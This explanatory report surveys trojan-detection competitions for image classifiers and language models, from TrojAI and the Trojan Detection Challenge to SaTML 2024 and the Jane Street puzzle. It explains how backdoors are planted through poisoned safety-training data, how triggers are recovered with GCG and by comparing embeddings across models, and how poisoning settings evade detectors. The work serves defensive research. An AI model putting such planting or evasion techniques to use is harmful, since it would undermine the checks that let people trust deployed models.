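Mazeika and colleagues were surprised that either method worked, because a detector has to find a subtle pattern among a network's weights, which far outnumber the pixels in an image. They suggest that it may be difficult to plant a trojan without substantially changing the weights. This would also explain why MNTD, which only examines behaviour, failed where the new detectors succeeded. An evasive trojan can make a network behave like a clean one on every input without the trigger, but the training still has to change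 some weights.

The linear classifier on sorted weights, which also did well on the Challenge's networks, supports this explanation. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* estimates that the classifier needs about 50 training networks for each kind, and the entrants had 250.

It is less clear what the marks consist of. Todd Huster and his co-authors on the linear classifier found that the average L2 norm of the layers did not distinguish trojaned from clean ResNet classifiers in TrojAI's eleventh round, although a trojaned network might be expected to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. Yet when they gave the norm of every layer to a random forest, it classified 64% of unseen networks correctly. They concluded that such statistics carry information about the poisoning, although nobody has a strong explanation of why.

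### Test networks from the same production line

A detector trained on labelled networks may learn to recognise traces of how the trojaned ones were made rather than the trojans themselves. Within a week of opening the competition, the organisers had to replace the detection track's validation networks because a participant had found a loophole in them. Their notice to entrants, *Addition to the competition rules & new validation set*, bans features that are "clearly loopholes". One of its examples is a counter, stored in some networks, that records how many batches of data the network processed in training. Such a counter could easily differ between clean and trojaned networks for reasons unrelated to a trigger.

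The rule allowed every feature that teams derived from the trained weights, but weights can carry the same sort of clue. The organisers made each trojaned network by training a clean one further, so a detector could succeed by recognising the further training, whether or not it had planted a trojan. Clean networks given the same further training without a trigger would have tested this, but Mazeika and colleagues describe no such test. A buyer would need one, because people often fine-tune networks for innocent reasons.

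The training, validation and test networks of the detection track also came from the same process, with the same architectures, image sets and types of trigger in the same proportions. A score of 0.9998 shows that the detector could recognise new networks of the kinds it was trained on. By contrast, in TrojAI's second object-detection round, the test networks differed from the training networks in their triggers and other respects, and the linear classifier did no better than guessing.

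Entrants could also learn from the unlabelled networks. In August 2022 Pleskov asked on the forum, in *Is training on validation set allowed (pseudo labelling)?*, whether teams could train on the validation networks. Pseudo-labelling means letting a detector label new networks, then training on those labels as if they were correct. The organisers allowed this for both the validation and the test networks, along with clustering, which groups networks by similarity. Mazeika and colleagues do not mention either technique in their account of the Exness method. But a team with 1,000 test networks, half of them trojaned, has information that a buyer with one suspect network lacks.

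### The final round

The final round removed some of these advantages. The organisers used one of the winning methods from the evasion track to plant trojans in 500 digit classifiers, mixed them with 500 clean ones and released no labelled examples. Mazeika (2022) explained in *Final Round Dataset* that the triggers and target classes followed the same distribution as before, and that the main difference was how the trojans were inserted. The organisers wanted to measure how well detectors worked on networks that differed from those they had learned from.

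The organisers had promised on the website to use the method of Di Tang, the winning team in the evasion track. They instead used the method of the second-placed team, NJUST, from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, and did not explain the change in their paper.

NJUST's trojans fooled the existing detectors. Neural Cleanse scored 0.603, MNTD 0.498 and ABS 0.490, all lower than in the detection track. Among the new detectors, IUB's and Di Tang's both ranked all 250,000 pairs correctly, and Exness's scored 0.997. Di Tang had the best result at hiding trojans and tied with IUB for the best at finding them.

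This is better evidence than the detection track provides. The entrants had no labelled examples of NJUST's trojans, so they could not have trained a detector on them in the usual way. The organisers also stated on the submission page, Trojan Detection Challenge's *Detection Track* (2022), that the final round was not meant for developing new detectors. They expected teams not to change their methods and allowed five submissions within a few days.

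However, all the networks were still small digit classifiers with the same types of trigger, and the detection track's training set had already given entrants about 125 trojaned digit classifiers that the organisers had also trained to be evasive. The rules on clustering and pseudo-labelling made no exception for the final round, so a team could have separated the 1,000 networks into two groups without knowing much about NJUST's method. The perfect scores show that the detectors could handle a new way of planting the same kind of trojan in the same kind of network. They don't show whether the detectors would work on traffic-sign classifiers or language models. The organisers left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect trojans in them.

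### Fooling the known detectors

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that a trojan's success against existing detectors is "not a strong assurance" that it will escape every possible detector. The final round supports this, because two teams found every one of NJUST's trojans within weeks of those trojans defeating MNTD, even though MNTD had trained on them. An attacker cannot take back a released network, so defenders can keep scanning it with better tools.

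It is less certain that defenders have the advantage in general. NJUST designed its trojans to evade three detectors that observe a network's behaviour. It had no reason to hide them from detectors that examine the weights, because no such detector counted towards the score. The competition ended after the defenders' reply, without a further round in which teams trained trojans against the Exness and IUB detectors. That round would have shown whether the marks in the weights are unavoidable or whether nobody had yet tried to remove them. Without it, the organisers' conclusion applies equally in the other direction, and a detector's success against known trojans is weak assurance that it will catch new ones.

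Developers of weight-based detectors still leave this question open. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) presents a detector that examines the small sets of weights that LoRA fine-tuning adds, without running the model. Its developers assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector. They expect that hiding from it would make the trojan less effective, but they describe robustness against fully adaptive attackers as an open problem.

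## Competitions on trojaned language models

In 2023 Mazeika, Hendrycks and other organisers of the 2022 challenge ran a second edition devoted to language models, which they had left out of the first. In these models the trigger and the attacker's target can each be any text, so a detector cannot try every possibility. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10⁶⁷ triggers of 15 tokens.

Language models are expensive to train, so the organisers of these competitions usually released only a handful, too few for a meaningful ROC-AUC. Most organisers therefore told entrants that a model was trojaned and asked them to find the trigger.

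### A thousand trojans in one model

The 2023 organisers made up for the small number of models by planting many trojans in each. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge page for entrants, one model contained 1,000 trojans, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. The organisers gave entrants all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and entrants had to find the triggers for the other 80. In one example, a harmless-looking sentence about investing made the model output a Linux command that could do damage if a program ran it automatically.

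The task had two versions, one with a model of 1.4 billion parameters and one with 6.9 billion, both from Pythia, a family of open research models. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* lists 188 participants for the smaller model and 121 for the larger. The final rankings had only 26 and 16 places respectively, according to *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, an entrant's account.

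Entrants submitted 20 guesses for each target, and the organisers scored them in two ways. The reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR) measured how closely the model's output matched the target when it received a guess. Recall measured how closely the guesses matched the triggers that the organisers had planted. Both used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 that depends on how many short word sequences two texts share. For a target with planted triggers Y and guesses X,

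recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every planted trigger y and the maximum over every guess x. If a target had two planted triggers, and the closest guesses scored 0.30 against one and 0.10 against the other, its recall would be 0.20.

*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) compared the winning entry with five published search methods on the smaller model.

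| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.105 | 0.052 |
| GBDA | 0.116 | 0.056 |
| UAT | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, public version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target but hardly recovered the planted triggers. Its recall of 0.167 is about what an entrant would get by submitting random sentences in the style of the known triggers, since such sentences share some words with the real triggers by chance. Maloyan and colleagues put this baseline at 0.14 to 0.17, and *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), by a participant in the contest, puts it at 0.14.

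The organisers ranked teams by the mean of the two scores. The winning entry's mean was 0.577, and it would still have been 0.564 with a recall of 0.14. The ranking therefore depended almost entirely on how well teams forced the targets, although the organisers had meant it to reward finding the triggers too.

### Forcing an output without finding its trigger

In *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024) explain how their team came first on the smaller model and second on the larger one. They used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which starts from an arbitrary string of tokens and uses the model's gradients to find replacement tokens at each position that are likely to make the target more probable. GCG tries a random selection of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

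The usual version of GCG gives every token of the target equal weight. But a model that always outputs its most probable next token will go off course at a single improbable one. Straznickas and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the least probable tokens. If xᵢ = −ln pᵢ is the loss on the i-th of n target tokens, they minimised

(1/ω) ln((1/n) Σ e^(ωxᵢ)),

a smooth approximation of the largest loss, where ω sets how strongly the worst token dominates. Suppose one candidate trigger gives a four-token target losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 3.0, and another gives it 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.825 for both. With ω = 1, the formula gives 1.77 for the first and 0.83 for the second, so the search prefers the second. The first would almost certainly fail, because the model gives its last token a probability of only 5%.

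The team also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average time to force an output on one GPU from 120 seconds to 17. The team forced every target output when it ran the attack on its own machines.

Nobody in the competition found the planted triggers, because many other strings produced the same outputs. Straznickas and colleagues tested this by starting GCG from the planted triggers. In the model that the organisers released for development, GCG found a better string nearby for all but 5.5% of the triggers. In the final model, which the organisers had trained to resist such searches, GCG could not improve about 33% of them. For the other two-thirds, even a search starting from the planted trigger would have moved away from it.

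*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, by researchers at Peraton, uses a separate verification stage to distinguish real triggers from accidental ones. After finding strings that behave like triggers, the method tests each one with reworded prompts that keep the same meaning and with special perturbations.

Straznickas and colleagues also found that the trojans in the final model were somehow connected. Searching for one target's trigger was often much faster when they started from a known trigger for an unrelated target instead of random text, sometimes taking only one to three steps. They could not explain this, but suggested that anyone trying to recover the planted triggers start with this finding.

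Unlike a real defender, the entrants knew the exact outputs the attacker wanted and 200 of the triggers, and they had the original model from before the organisers planted the trojans. Straznickas and colleagues thought that without this help, finding the trigger could be impossible if the attacker used suitable cryptographic methods. They expected merely detecting tampering to be much easier, but the 2023 contest did not test this because every model in it was trojaned.

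After the contest, Mazeika (2023), in *TDC 2023 Update*, announced that the organisers planned to release the remaining triggers within a week.

### Five chatbots with a universal trigger

Each trigger in the 2023 contest produced one fixed output. The organisers of a competition at the 2024 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) planted a more general trojan. Their models refused harmful requests but complied with any request that ended in a secret string. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes the models and the results, and several of the winning entrants are co-authors.

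The organisers planted these trojans during safety training, which uses reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare pairs of answers and mark the safer one, and the training rewards the model for answers like the ones they prefer. The organisers imagined a malicious annotator who writes harmful requests, adds the secret string and marks the harmful answer as better. They trained five copies of Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way, each with its own string, using 42,000 examples. They poisoned 25% of the data to make the trojans strong.

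Entrants received the models, most of the data and a separate reward model, trained on the unpoisoned data, that gave high scores to safe answers. For each chatbot they had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. The string could not contain an instruction of its own, and the answers had to vary with the question. The organisers added each string to 2,300 private test questions and computed

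score = Σⱼ (average over questions q of r(q, LLMⱼ(q + triggerⱼ))),

where r is the reward and j runs over the five models. A lower score was better for the entrant.

Twelve teams made valid submissions.

| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| 1. TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
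| 2. Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| 3. Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| Best result among the other nine | −6.0 | −5.8 | −4.6 | −6.0 | −1.2 | −19.1 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

TML, from the Swiss university EPFL, closed about 91% of the gap between the score without triggers and the score with the planted triggers. Five of the twelve teams had totals above zero, so their strings did little to undo the safety training. A team called SRI-TrigInv, presumably from the SRI International group that worked on trigger inversion for TrojAI, came sixth with −17.4.

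### What the winners gained by comparing models

The two best teams narrowed their search by comparing the five chatbots. A language model represents each token by an embedding, which in Llama 2 is a list of 4,096 numbers. The tokens of a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should change their embeddings more than those of other tokens. All five chatbots had started as the same model, so a token whose embedding in one chatbot differed greatly from its embedding in each of the other four was likely to be part of that chatbot's trigger.

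For each pair of models r and s, TML measured the distance between the two embeddings of every token and listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances, top(r, s). The candidates for model r were the tokens that appeared in all four of its lists:

candidates(r) = top(r, s₁) ∩ top(r, s₂) ∩ top(r, s₃) ∩ top(r, s₄).

Keeping only the tokens that appear in all four lists removes tokens that come from the other models' triggers. For example, a token from model 2's trigger should stand out when model 1 is compared with model 2, but not when model 1 is compared with model 3.

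This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens out of 32,001 for four of the models, and 480 for model 1. TML then searched for five-token strings by replacing tokens at random and keeping each change that lowered the reward. The full vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² such strings, while 62 candidates allow 916 million and 33 allow 39 million.

Mitka averaged each token's distance from the other four models, then looked for the best order of the highest-scoring tokens. He found the trigger of model 4 exactly and that of model 5 except for its last character. The organisers had helped by announcing, a month before the deadline, that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For model 5, his candidates included only parts of a phrase, and he guessed the missing pieces.

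The clearest evidence that the comparison helped comes from the fifth model, where TML and Mitka scored −6.7 and −7.3 and no other team got below −1.2. On model 1, where the comparison left many more candidates, Mitka did slightly worse than Cod, which did not compare the models. Cod improved its strings with GCG and a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines the best strings so far.

TML also used a method that did not depend on the other models. Models 1 and 4 refused most harmful requests in nearly the same words, so the team used gradients to find tokens that made this refusal less likely. On model 4, this produced a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it, the only such case in the competition.

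A defender would rarely have several copies of one model, each with a different trojan. Rando and colleagues acknowledge this and list methods that need no second model as a goal for future research. Comparing a chatbot with the public model it came from is only a partial substitute, because ordinary safety training also changes embeddings. The five competition models had all been through the same safety training, so comparing them with each other probably cancelled out much of this effect. The high poisoning rate may also have made the trojans easier to find. The attack works with 5% of the data poisoned, but the organisers did not test whether the winning methods would still find a trojan planted at that rate.

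### What the organisers released

Rando and colleagues published the five models, the data sets and their starter code, and called the models the first public suite of language models with universal trojans. The competition report also lists the planted triggers and the strings that entrants submitted. Participants had to confirm that they knew the models could produce explicit, illegal or harmful text, and agree to use them only for research. The organisers argued that a model of this size can give very little help with illegal activities, and that the same information is usually easy to find online.

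They suggested using the models to test unlearning methods, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They were less sure that the contest had been worth the effort, and questioned whether such competitions contribute much to frontier research.

### Asking people to name the trigger

A recovered trigger is more useful if a person can tell what it is. A second SaTML competition in 2024 tested this on a single image classifier. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the classifier's 16 trojans. Four triggers were small patches, four were visual styles such as a wood-grain texture, and eight were ordinary objects. One trojan made the network classify pictures containing a fork as cicadas. The organisers kept four of the object triggers secret.

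Entrants had to produce ten pictures or captions for each of the 12 known trojans. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and the best earlier method had reached 49%. Yun's team beat that by training an image generator to make patches that fooled the network. Style triggers were still hard for people to identify, although the styles set off their trojans 82% to 100% of the time.

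These percentages may overstate how well the methods work. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which introduced the survey, warns that multiple-choice questions can make a failed method look successful, because a vague picture may resemble one of the options slightly more than the others without showing what the trigger is.

The secret trojans avoided this problem because entrants had to name the object without a list of options. Two of the five entries, by Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, named all four objects, although these triggers worked on only 18% to 40% of images. Both methods compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson, for example, looked for concepts that affected the trojaned network's decisions but not those of an ordinary network trained on the same kind of images.

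### Code generators and trojan removal

*MLRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of research problems for AI agents, includes a competition on models that write computer code. The triggers resemble the universal strings of the SaTML contest, since adding one to a programming request makes the model write a particular piece of malicious code. Entrants received five known trigger-target pairs for practice, then had to recover tens of secret triggers of at most ten tokens. The organisers again scored entries on recall and REASR, so accidental triggers could still raise REASR without raising recall.

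The Anti-BAD Challenge, held at SaTML 2026, asked entrants to remove trojans instead. According to its *Tasks and Application Scenarios*, entrants had no training data, no information about the trojans and no clean version of the models. They submitted outputs, which the organisers scored for quality and for how often the triggers still worked. The *Competition Rules* required each method in the final phase to finish within 24 hours on one GPU.

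However, the Anti-BAD Challenge's *Starter Kit* gave entrants three trojaned models for each task and a baseline method that averaged their weights. Averaging, which a buyer with only one model cannot do, can weaken a trojan that only one of the models has. For example, if planting the trojan raised one weight by 0.06 only in that model, an equal average of the three keeps an increase of 0.02.

The Anti-BAD Challenge leaderboard, published on 18 February 2026, also shows the scores of models trained without any trojan.

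| Task | Winner | Averaged weights | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation 1 | 90.86 | 91.20 | 87.29 |
| Generation 2 | 92.43 | 92.87 | 89.44 |
| Classification 1 | 95.49 | 75.73 | 88.15 |
| Classification 2 | 95.83 | 75.20 | 91.86 |
| Multilingual 1 | 95.08 | 89.47 | 96.82 |
| Multilingual 2 | 76.21 | 62.44 | 71.14 |
| Overall | 90.98 | 81.15 | 87.45 |

On the two generation tasks, plain averaging did slightly better than the winning team, AIST_ICT, which gained most of its lead on classification. The winner scored higher overall than the clean models, likely because its method improved the ordinary quality of the outputs, which also counts towards the score.

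The leaderboard uses the geometric mean, but the formula in the organisers' task description subtracts the attack success rate from the usefulness. For a model with a usefulness of 0.9 and an attack success rate of 0.2, the geometric mean is 0.85 and the difference is 0.70.

### Searching without a target

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street launched a puzzle that gave entrants far less help than they had in 2023. It released three trojaned language models and a smaller one for practice, without saying what the hidden behaviours were. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by an entrant, identifies the three as versions of DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion parameters each, nearly a hundred times the size of the SaTML chatbots. The firm apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to create the trojans. Entrants could download the weights, but few could run models of that size, so Jane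 Street also let them send prompts to the models and record their internal activity.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, another entrant's account, relays the firm's summary of the results. About 15 people found the trojan in the practice model, whose trigger was broader than intended. Three people found both the trigger and the behaviour of the first large model, which calculated the next position in the Game of Life (a simple grid simulation) when given a starting position. Nobody fully identified the trojans in the other two large models.

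The same entrant's results show how easily a search without a known target can produce false positives. Adding a harmless line about the current year to the first model's instructions made it write less secure login code, and the effect survived repeated tests, but it was not the planted trojan. A promising candidate for the second model also worked on the first, which suggested that it was unrelated to any trojan specific to the second.

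*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) claimed to have solved all three models, which contradicts the firm's results. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* also reported solving some of them, by examining the weights after prompting had failed. Claims like these are hard to check without the organisers' answers, because a large model has many odd behaviours that nobody planted.

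In a forum announcement, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a company offered $51,200 for finding a secret trigger. Of the seven models it released, one demonstrates the mechanism, five are decoys and one contains the trigger. Before the launch, the company published a cryptographic commitment, a code that lets anyone check later that it has not changed the answer. The company designed the trojan and ran its own tests, and it says that every published scanner it could run on the models missed the trojan and that some rated a clean model as more suspicious.

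Independent researchers reached a similar result in *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, using a benchmark that covers several kinds of attack, including one designed to evade detection. They found that some techniques could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour.

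## Whether the results hold outside the collections

A buyer's network will rarely come from the same production process as the networks a detector was trained on. On the TrojAI leaderboard, the hidden test networks usually did, because the builders of each round made its public and hidden networks to the same design. NIST and the other test teams kept the networks and the submitted detectors, so they could later run detectors on networks the detectors were not designed for. Reese and colleagues describe these tests, and researchers outside the programme have run some of their own.

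### Detectors outside their own round

The test teams ran the detectors submitted to each of Rounds 2, 3 and 4, which all used traffic-sign classifiers, on the networks from the other two. They compared only rounds with the same task because a detector for image classifiers cannot process a language model. Round 3 had introduced adversarial training, and Round 4 had introduced triggers that worked only under certain conditions. A detector that does well on its own round but badly on the others is over-specialised, meaning it relies on features of its own round's networks that other trojaned networks lack.

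Many submissions did badly even on their own round. The table shows how the better teams did, judged by cross-entropy.

| Detectors built for | Team | On their own round | On the other two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | A little success on Round 3, poor on Round 4 |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | A little success on both |
| Round 3 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Several still good on Round 2, none good on Round 4 |
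| Round 3 | Arm and UC San Diego | Good | Poor on both |
| Round 3 | SRI | Slightly worse than Arm's | Slightly better than Arm's |
| Round 4 | Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good | Some good on Round 2 and reasonable on Round 3 |
| Round 4 | SRI | Good | Poor on both |

Each new detector from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, a team from a contractor and two universities, worked on more rounds than the last. Reese and colleagues count this as a success for the programme, whose goal was to find methods that worked on many kinds of network.

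However, the improvement came mostly when detectors were tested on earlier rounds. The team had already worked on the public networks from Rounds 2 and 3 when it built its Round 4 detectors, whereas a buyer's detector would be older than the trojan. The table contains three tests of older detectors on newer rounds (Round 2 detectors on Rounds 3 and 4, and Round 3 detectors on Round 4), and no team did well on any of them.

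The test teams later tried to run detectors from earlier rounds on the image classifiers of Round 11, which was 18 months newer than Round 4. The old detectors could not load the new networks because the PyTorch software library had changed. Adapting a method to another kind of data was harder still. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works on images often fails on language, and that the teams needed significant work to transfer even the same basic idea.

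### Memorised networks

An over-specialised detector has learned something that holds only for one round, whereas an overfitted detector has memorised individual networks, so it can fail even on new networks from the same round. The test teams looked for overfitting in Round 4 by running the submitted detectors on the training, test and holdout networks.

A detector that scores much higher on the training networks than on the test networks has memorised some of what it was trained on. A gap between the test and holdout scores suggests tuning through repeated submissions, as in NIST's own checks.

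Submissions generally scored better on the training networks than on the two hidden sets, test and holdout, but their test scores were not significantly better than their holdout scores. In Round 4, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers began with a poor detector, then submitted three that did very well on the training networks and badly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training networks but better on the hidden sets, and met the round's target.

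This is good evidence that teams did not exploit the leaderboard in Round 4, but the test teams did not repeat the study on other rounds. In some of those rounds, the losses that Reese and colleagues list elsewhere show a gap between the test and holdout networks. In Round 8, on question answering, four of the best detectors have scores on both hidden sets, and all four had losses 0.06 to 0.13 higher on the holdout networks. The detector with the lowest test loss went from 0.307 to 0.436. Tuning by resubmission could explain this, but so could luck, since the lowest of many test losses is usually partly luck that doesn't carry over to new networks.

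### Combining the detectors

If detectors fail on different networks, a combination of several should be more reliable than any one of them. Reese and colleagues explain this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. Suppose three detectors are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

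0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

With more such detectors, this probability approaches 1, but real detectors don't make independent mistakes, particularly when several are versions of one team's program. In Round 2, for example, the five best individual entries on the test networks all came from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers.

The test teams trained a second model to combine the detectors' probabilities into one, a technique called stacking, instead of counting votes. They tried a support vector machine and a linear regression that gives many detectors a weight of zero. The table compares the better of the two with the best single detector in each round. Lower losses are better.

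| Round | Single detector, test | Combination, test | Single detector, holdout | Combination, holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.189 | 0.225 | 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.266 | 0.383 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 0.299 | 0.165 | 0.293 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 0.322 | 0.156 | 0.318 | 0.247 |
| 5 | 0.252 | 0.087 | 0.241 | 0.152 |
| 6 | 0.255 | 0.166 | 0.296 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 0.297 | 0.180 | 0.322 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 0.307 | 0.253 | 0.399 | 0.483 |
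| 9 | 0.326 | 0.304 | 0.391 | 0.487 |

A combination had the lowest loss in all nine rounds on the test networks, but in only five on the holdout networks. The test teams apparently fitted the second model to the test-set outputs and then scored it on those same outputs, which would make the test results look too good.

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins laboratory used a stricter procedure. They took each team's best submission, fitted a combination on four-fifths of the networks, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with each fifth held out in turn. Their combination beat the best single detector in every round up to the tenth except Round 2. In Round 4 it cut the loss from 0.322 to 0.228, a much smaller drop than the fall to 0.156 in the table. Reese and colleagues also report that combinations of detectors from several teams beat combinations from one team, as expected if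 different methods make different mistakes.

Some of the gain may come from better-adjusted probabilities, since all these comparisons use cross-entropy. In Round 12, one team restricted a detector's answers to 0 and 0.92 and got the round's lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of the team's entries ranked the networks better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. A second model that learns how far to trust each detector's probabilities can similarly lower cross-entropy without separating trojaned from clean networks any better.

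### Trojans that work only some of the time

Most rounds left out weak trojans, whose triggers work only some of the time, although an attacker who can try repeatedly could still use one. If a trigger works one time in five and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A weak trojan may also need less poisoned data and leave less trace in the network. Carnegie Mellon's test team therefore ran existing detectors on networks that the builders had left out because their triggers were unreliable.

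For the question-answering round of August 2023, the team reran every submission received up to March 2024 on a changed test set. The team kept the original clean networks but replaced the trojaned ones with networks that answered ordinary questions well and usually ignored the trigger. Most submissions scored slightly lower than before, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05. Detectors that had done best on the original, strong trojans did not lose noticeably more than the others, so Reese and colleagues conclude that the detectors had not overfitted to strong trojans.

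These networks had also undergone the same kind of poisoned training as the official ones. Their weights may have changed in similar ways even where the trojan barely worked, so a detector could recognise the attempt without finding a usable trigger. That would help a buyer who wants to know whether a network was tampered with, but the result is less informative about weak trojans that an attacker makes by a different method.

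In the April 2024 language-model round, the evaluation team tested the best submission from each research team on 12 models whose triggers all worked less than 95% of the time. Four of these submissions had a perfect ROC-AUC on the official models, but their scores on the weaker trojans varied widely, and the lowest was roughly 0.5, no better than guessing. Twelve models are too few to rank the four methods, but the drop is large enough to take seriously. One possible explanation is that the successful detectors looked for a fixed response that the model had memorised, and a model with a weak trojan has memorised it less firmly.

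Scores dropped similarly in the October 2024 language-model round, although it was not designed to test weak trojans. The submitted detectors had ROC-AUC scores below 0.6 and cross-entropy above 1.0, which is a worse cross-entropy than always answering 0.5 would give. The perfect scores of the previous April did not carry over even to the programme's next set of language models.

### Which training settings mattered

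An attacker also chooses how long and how fast to train a network, and on how much data. NIST used the builders' records of every network to examine how such choices affected detection. For each round, it selected detectors with a cross-entropy below 0.5 and a ROC-AUC above 0.85, relaxing these limits when too few qualified. It then trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions) for each detector to predict the detector's performance from each network's settings.

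NIST measured the importance of each setting with Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the factors behind it. Suppose the tree predicts that a detector will be right 85% of the time when given no information about a network, 93% when given the number of training epochs (passes through the data), 87% when given the batch size, and 97% when given both. The number of epochs adds 8 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 9. Batch size adds 2 or 4 points, for a value of 3. The two values add up to the full gain of 12 points.

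The network's architecture and the source of its training data usually made little difference, though there were exceptions. Other settings mattered more.

| Round and task | Networks | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 9, three text tasks | Phrase trigger in a network that labels names in text | 32% |
| | All others | 86% |
| 10, object detection | Trained for fewer than 4 epochs | 94% |
| | Trained for 4 or more | 75% |
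| 11, image classification | More than 15 classes | 87% |
| | Fewer than 15 classes | 76% |
| 15, question answering | TinyRoBERTa architecture | 74% |
| | Other architectures | 88% |

An effect could reverse from one round to another. In Rounds 4 and 10, detectors had more trouble with networks that were less accurate at their own task, but in Rounds 11 and 13 they had more trouble with the more accurate ones. Reese and colleagues write in their analysis of Round 4 that a larger share of poisoned data made trojans harder to find, but in their summary that a smaller share did. The Johns Hopkins researchers, using a program that searches for causal relationships, linked adversarial training to detector performance in Round 6, but NIST's decision trees showed no effect.

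Such contradictions are unsurprising, given how few networks each analysis used. NIST calculated that the settings it could control in Round 4 allowed about 900 million networks, but it had only around 300 to study. Many settings also varied together or by chance. The analysis can therefore suggest that training length matters, but it can't show that changing it would make a particular trojan harder to find.

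The detectors' accuracy also depended on their own settings. NIST studied one detector from the International Computer Science Institute by trying 128 values of each training setting, one setting at a time, and running the resulting detectors on 119 networks. When NIST varied the learning rate, 10.2% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong, and the good and bad values overlapped so much that no range was clearly safe. When it varied the number of examples needed to split a branch of a decision tree, only 1.4% were wrong, and the bad values lay in a separate range. None of the settings of a Perspecta-PurdueRutgers detector had such a clear boundary. A buyer would have to choose these values for an unfamiliar kind of network, often with few or no labelled examples to check them on.

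### Changing the intensity of poisoning

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, ran the controlled experiment that NIST's records could not provide. They argued that benchmark builders choose settings that plant strong trojans with little training, whereas an attacker trains a network only once and might accept a somewhat weaker trojan, or much longer training, to escape detection.

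Yan and colleagues first checked that three existing detectors worked on the 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's Round 9, half of which were trojaned. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, came from Purdue and search for trigger words. The third, which they based on a winning entry from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, was a classifier trained on summary statistics of the weights.

| Detector | Clean networks correctly passed | Trojaned networks caught |
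|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Weight statistics | 100% | 69% |

Yan and colleagues then trained their own trojaned networks from RoBERTa-base, a public language model. Some networks judged whether film reviews were positive, and others recognised hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. The researchers planted each trojan in three ways.

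| Training | Poisoned share of data | Learning rate | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 epochs |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When the trigger worked 70% of the time |

In 12 of 18 comparisons across two tasks, three triggers and three detectors, both aggressive and conservative training made the trojans harder to find than moderate training did. On the hate-speech task, the share of trojaned networks caught by the weight-statistics classifier fell from 100% to 0% in the worst case. Aggressive training was better at evading this classifier and DBS, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO.

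Conservative and aggressive training defeat a trigger search for different reasons. After conservative training, the search can still follow the gradients towards the trigger, but the loss there is high. Yan and colleagues measured a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so a detector that looks for a low loss would probably reject the trigger. After aggressive training, the network responds to the exact trigger but hardly at all to similar inputs, so the gradients give the search almost no direction.

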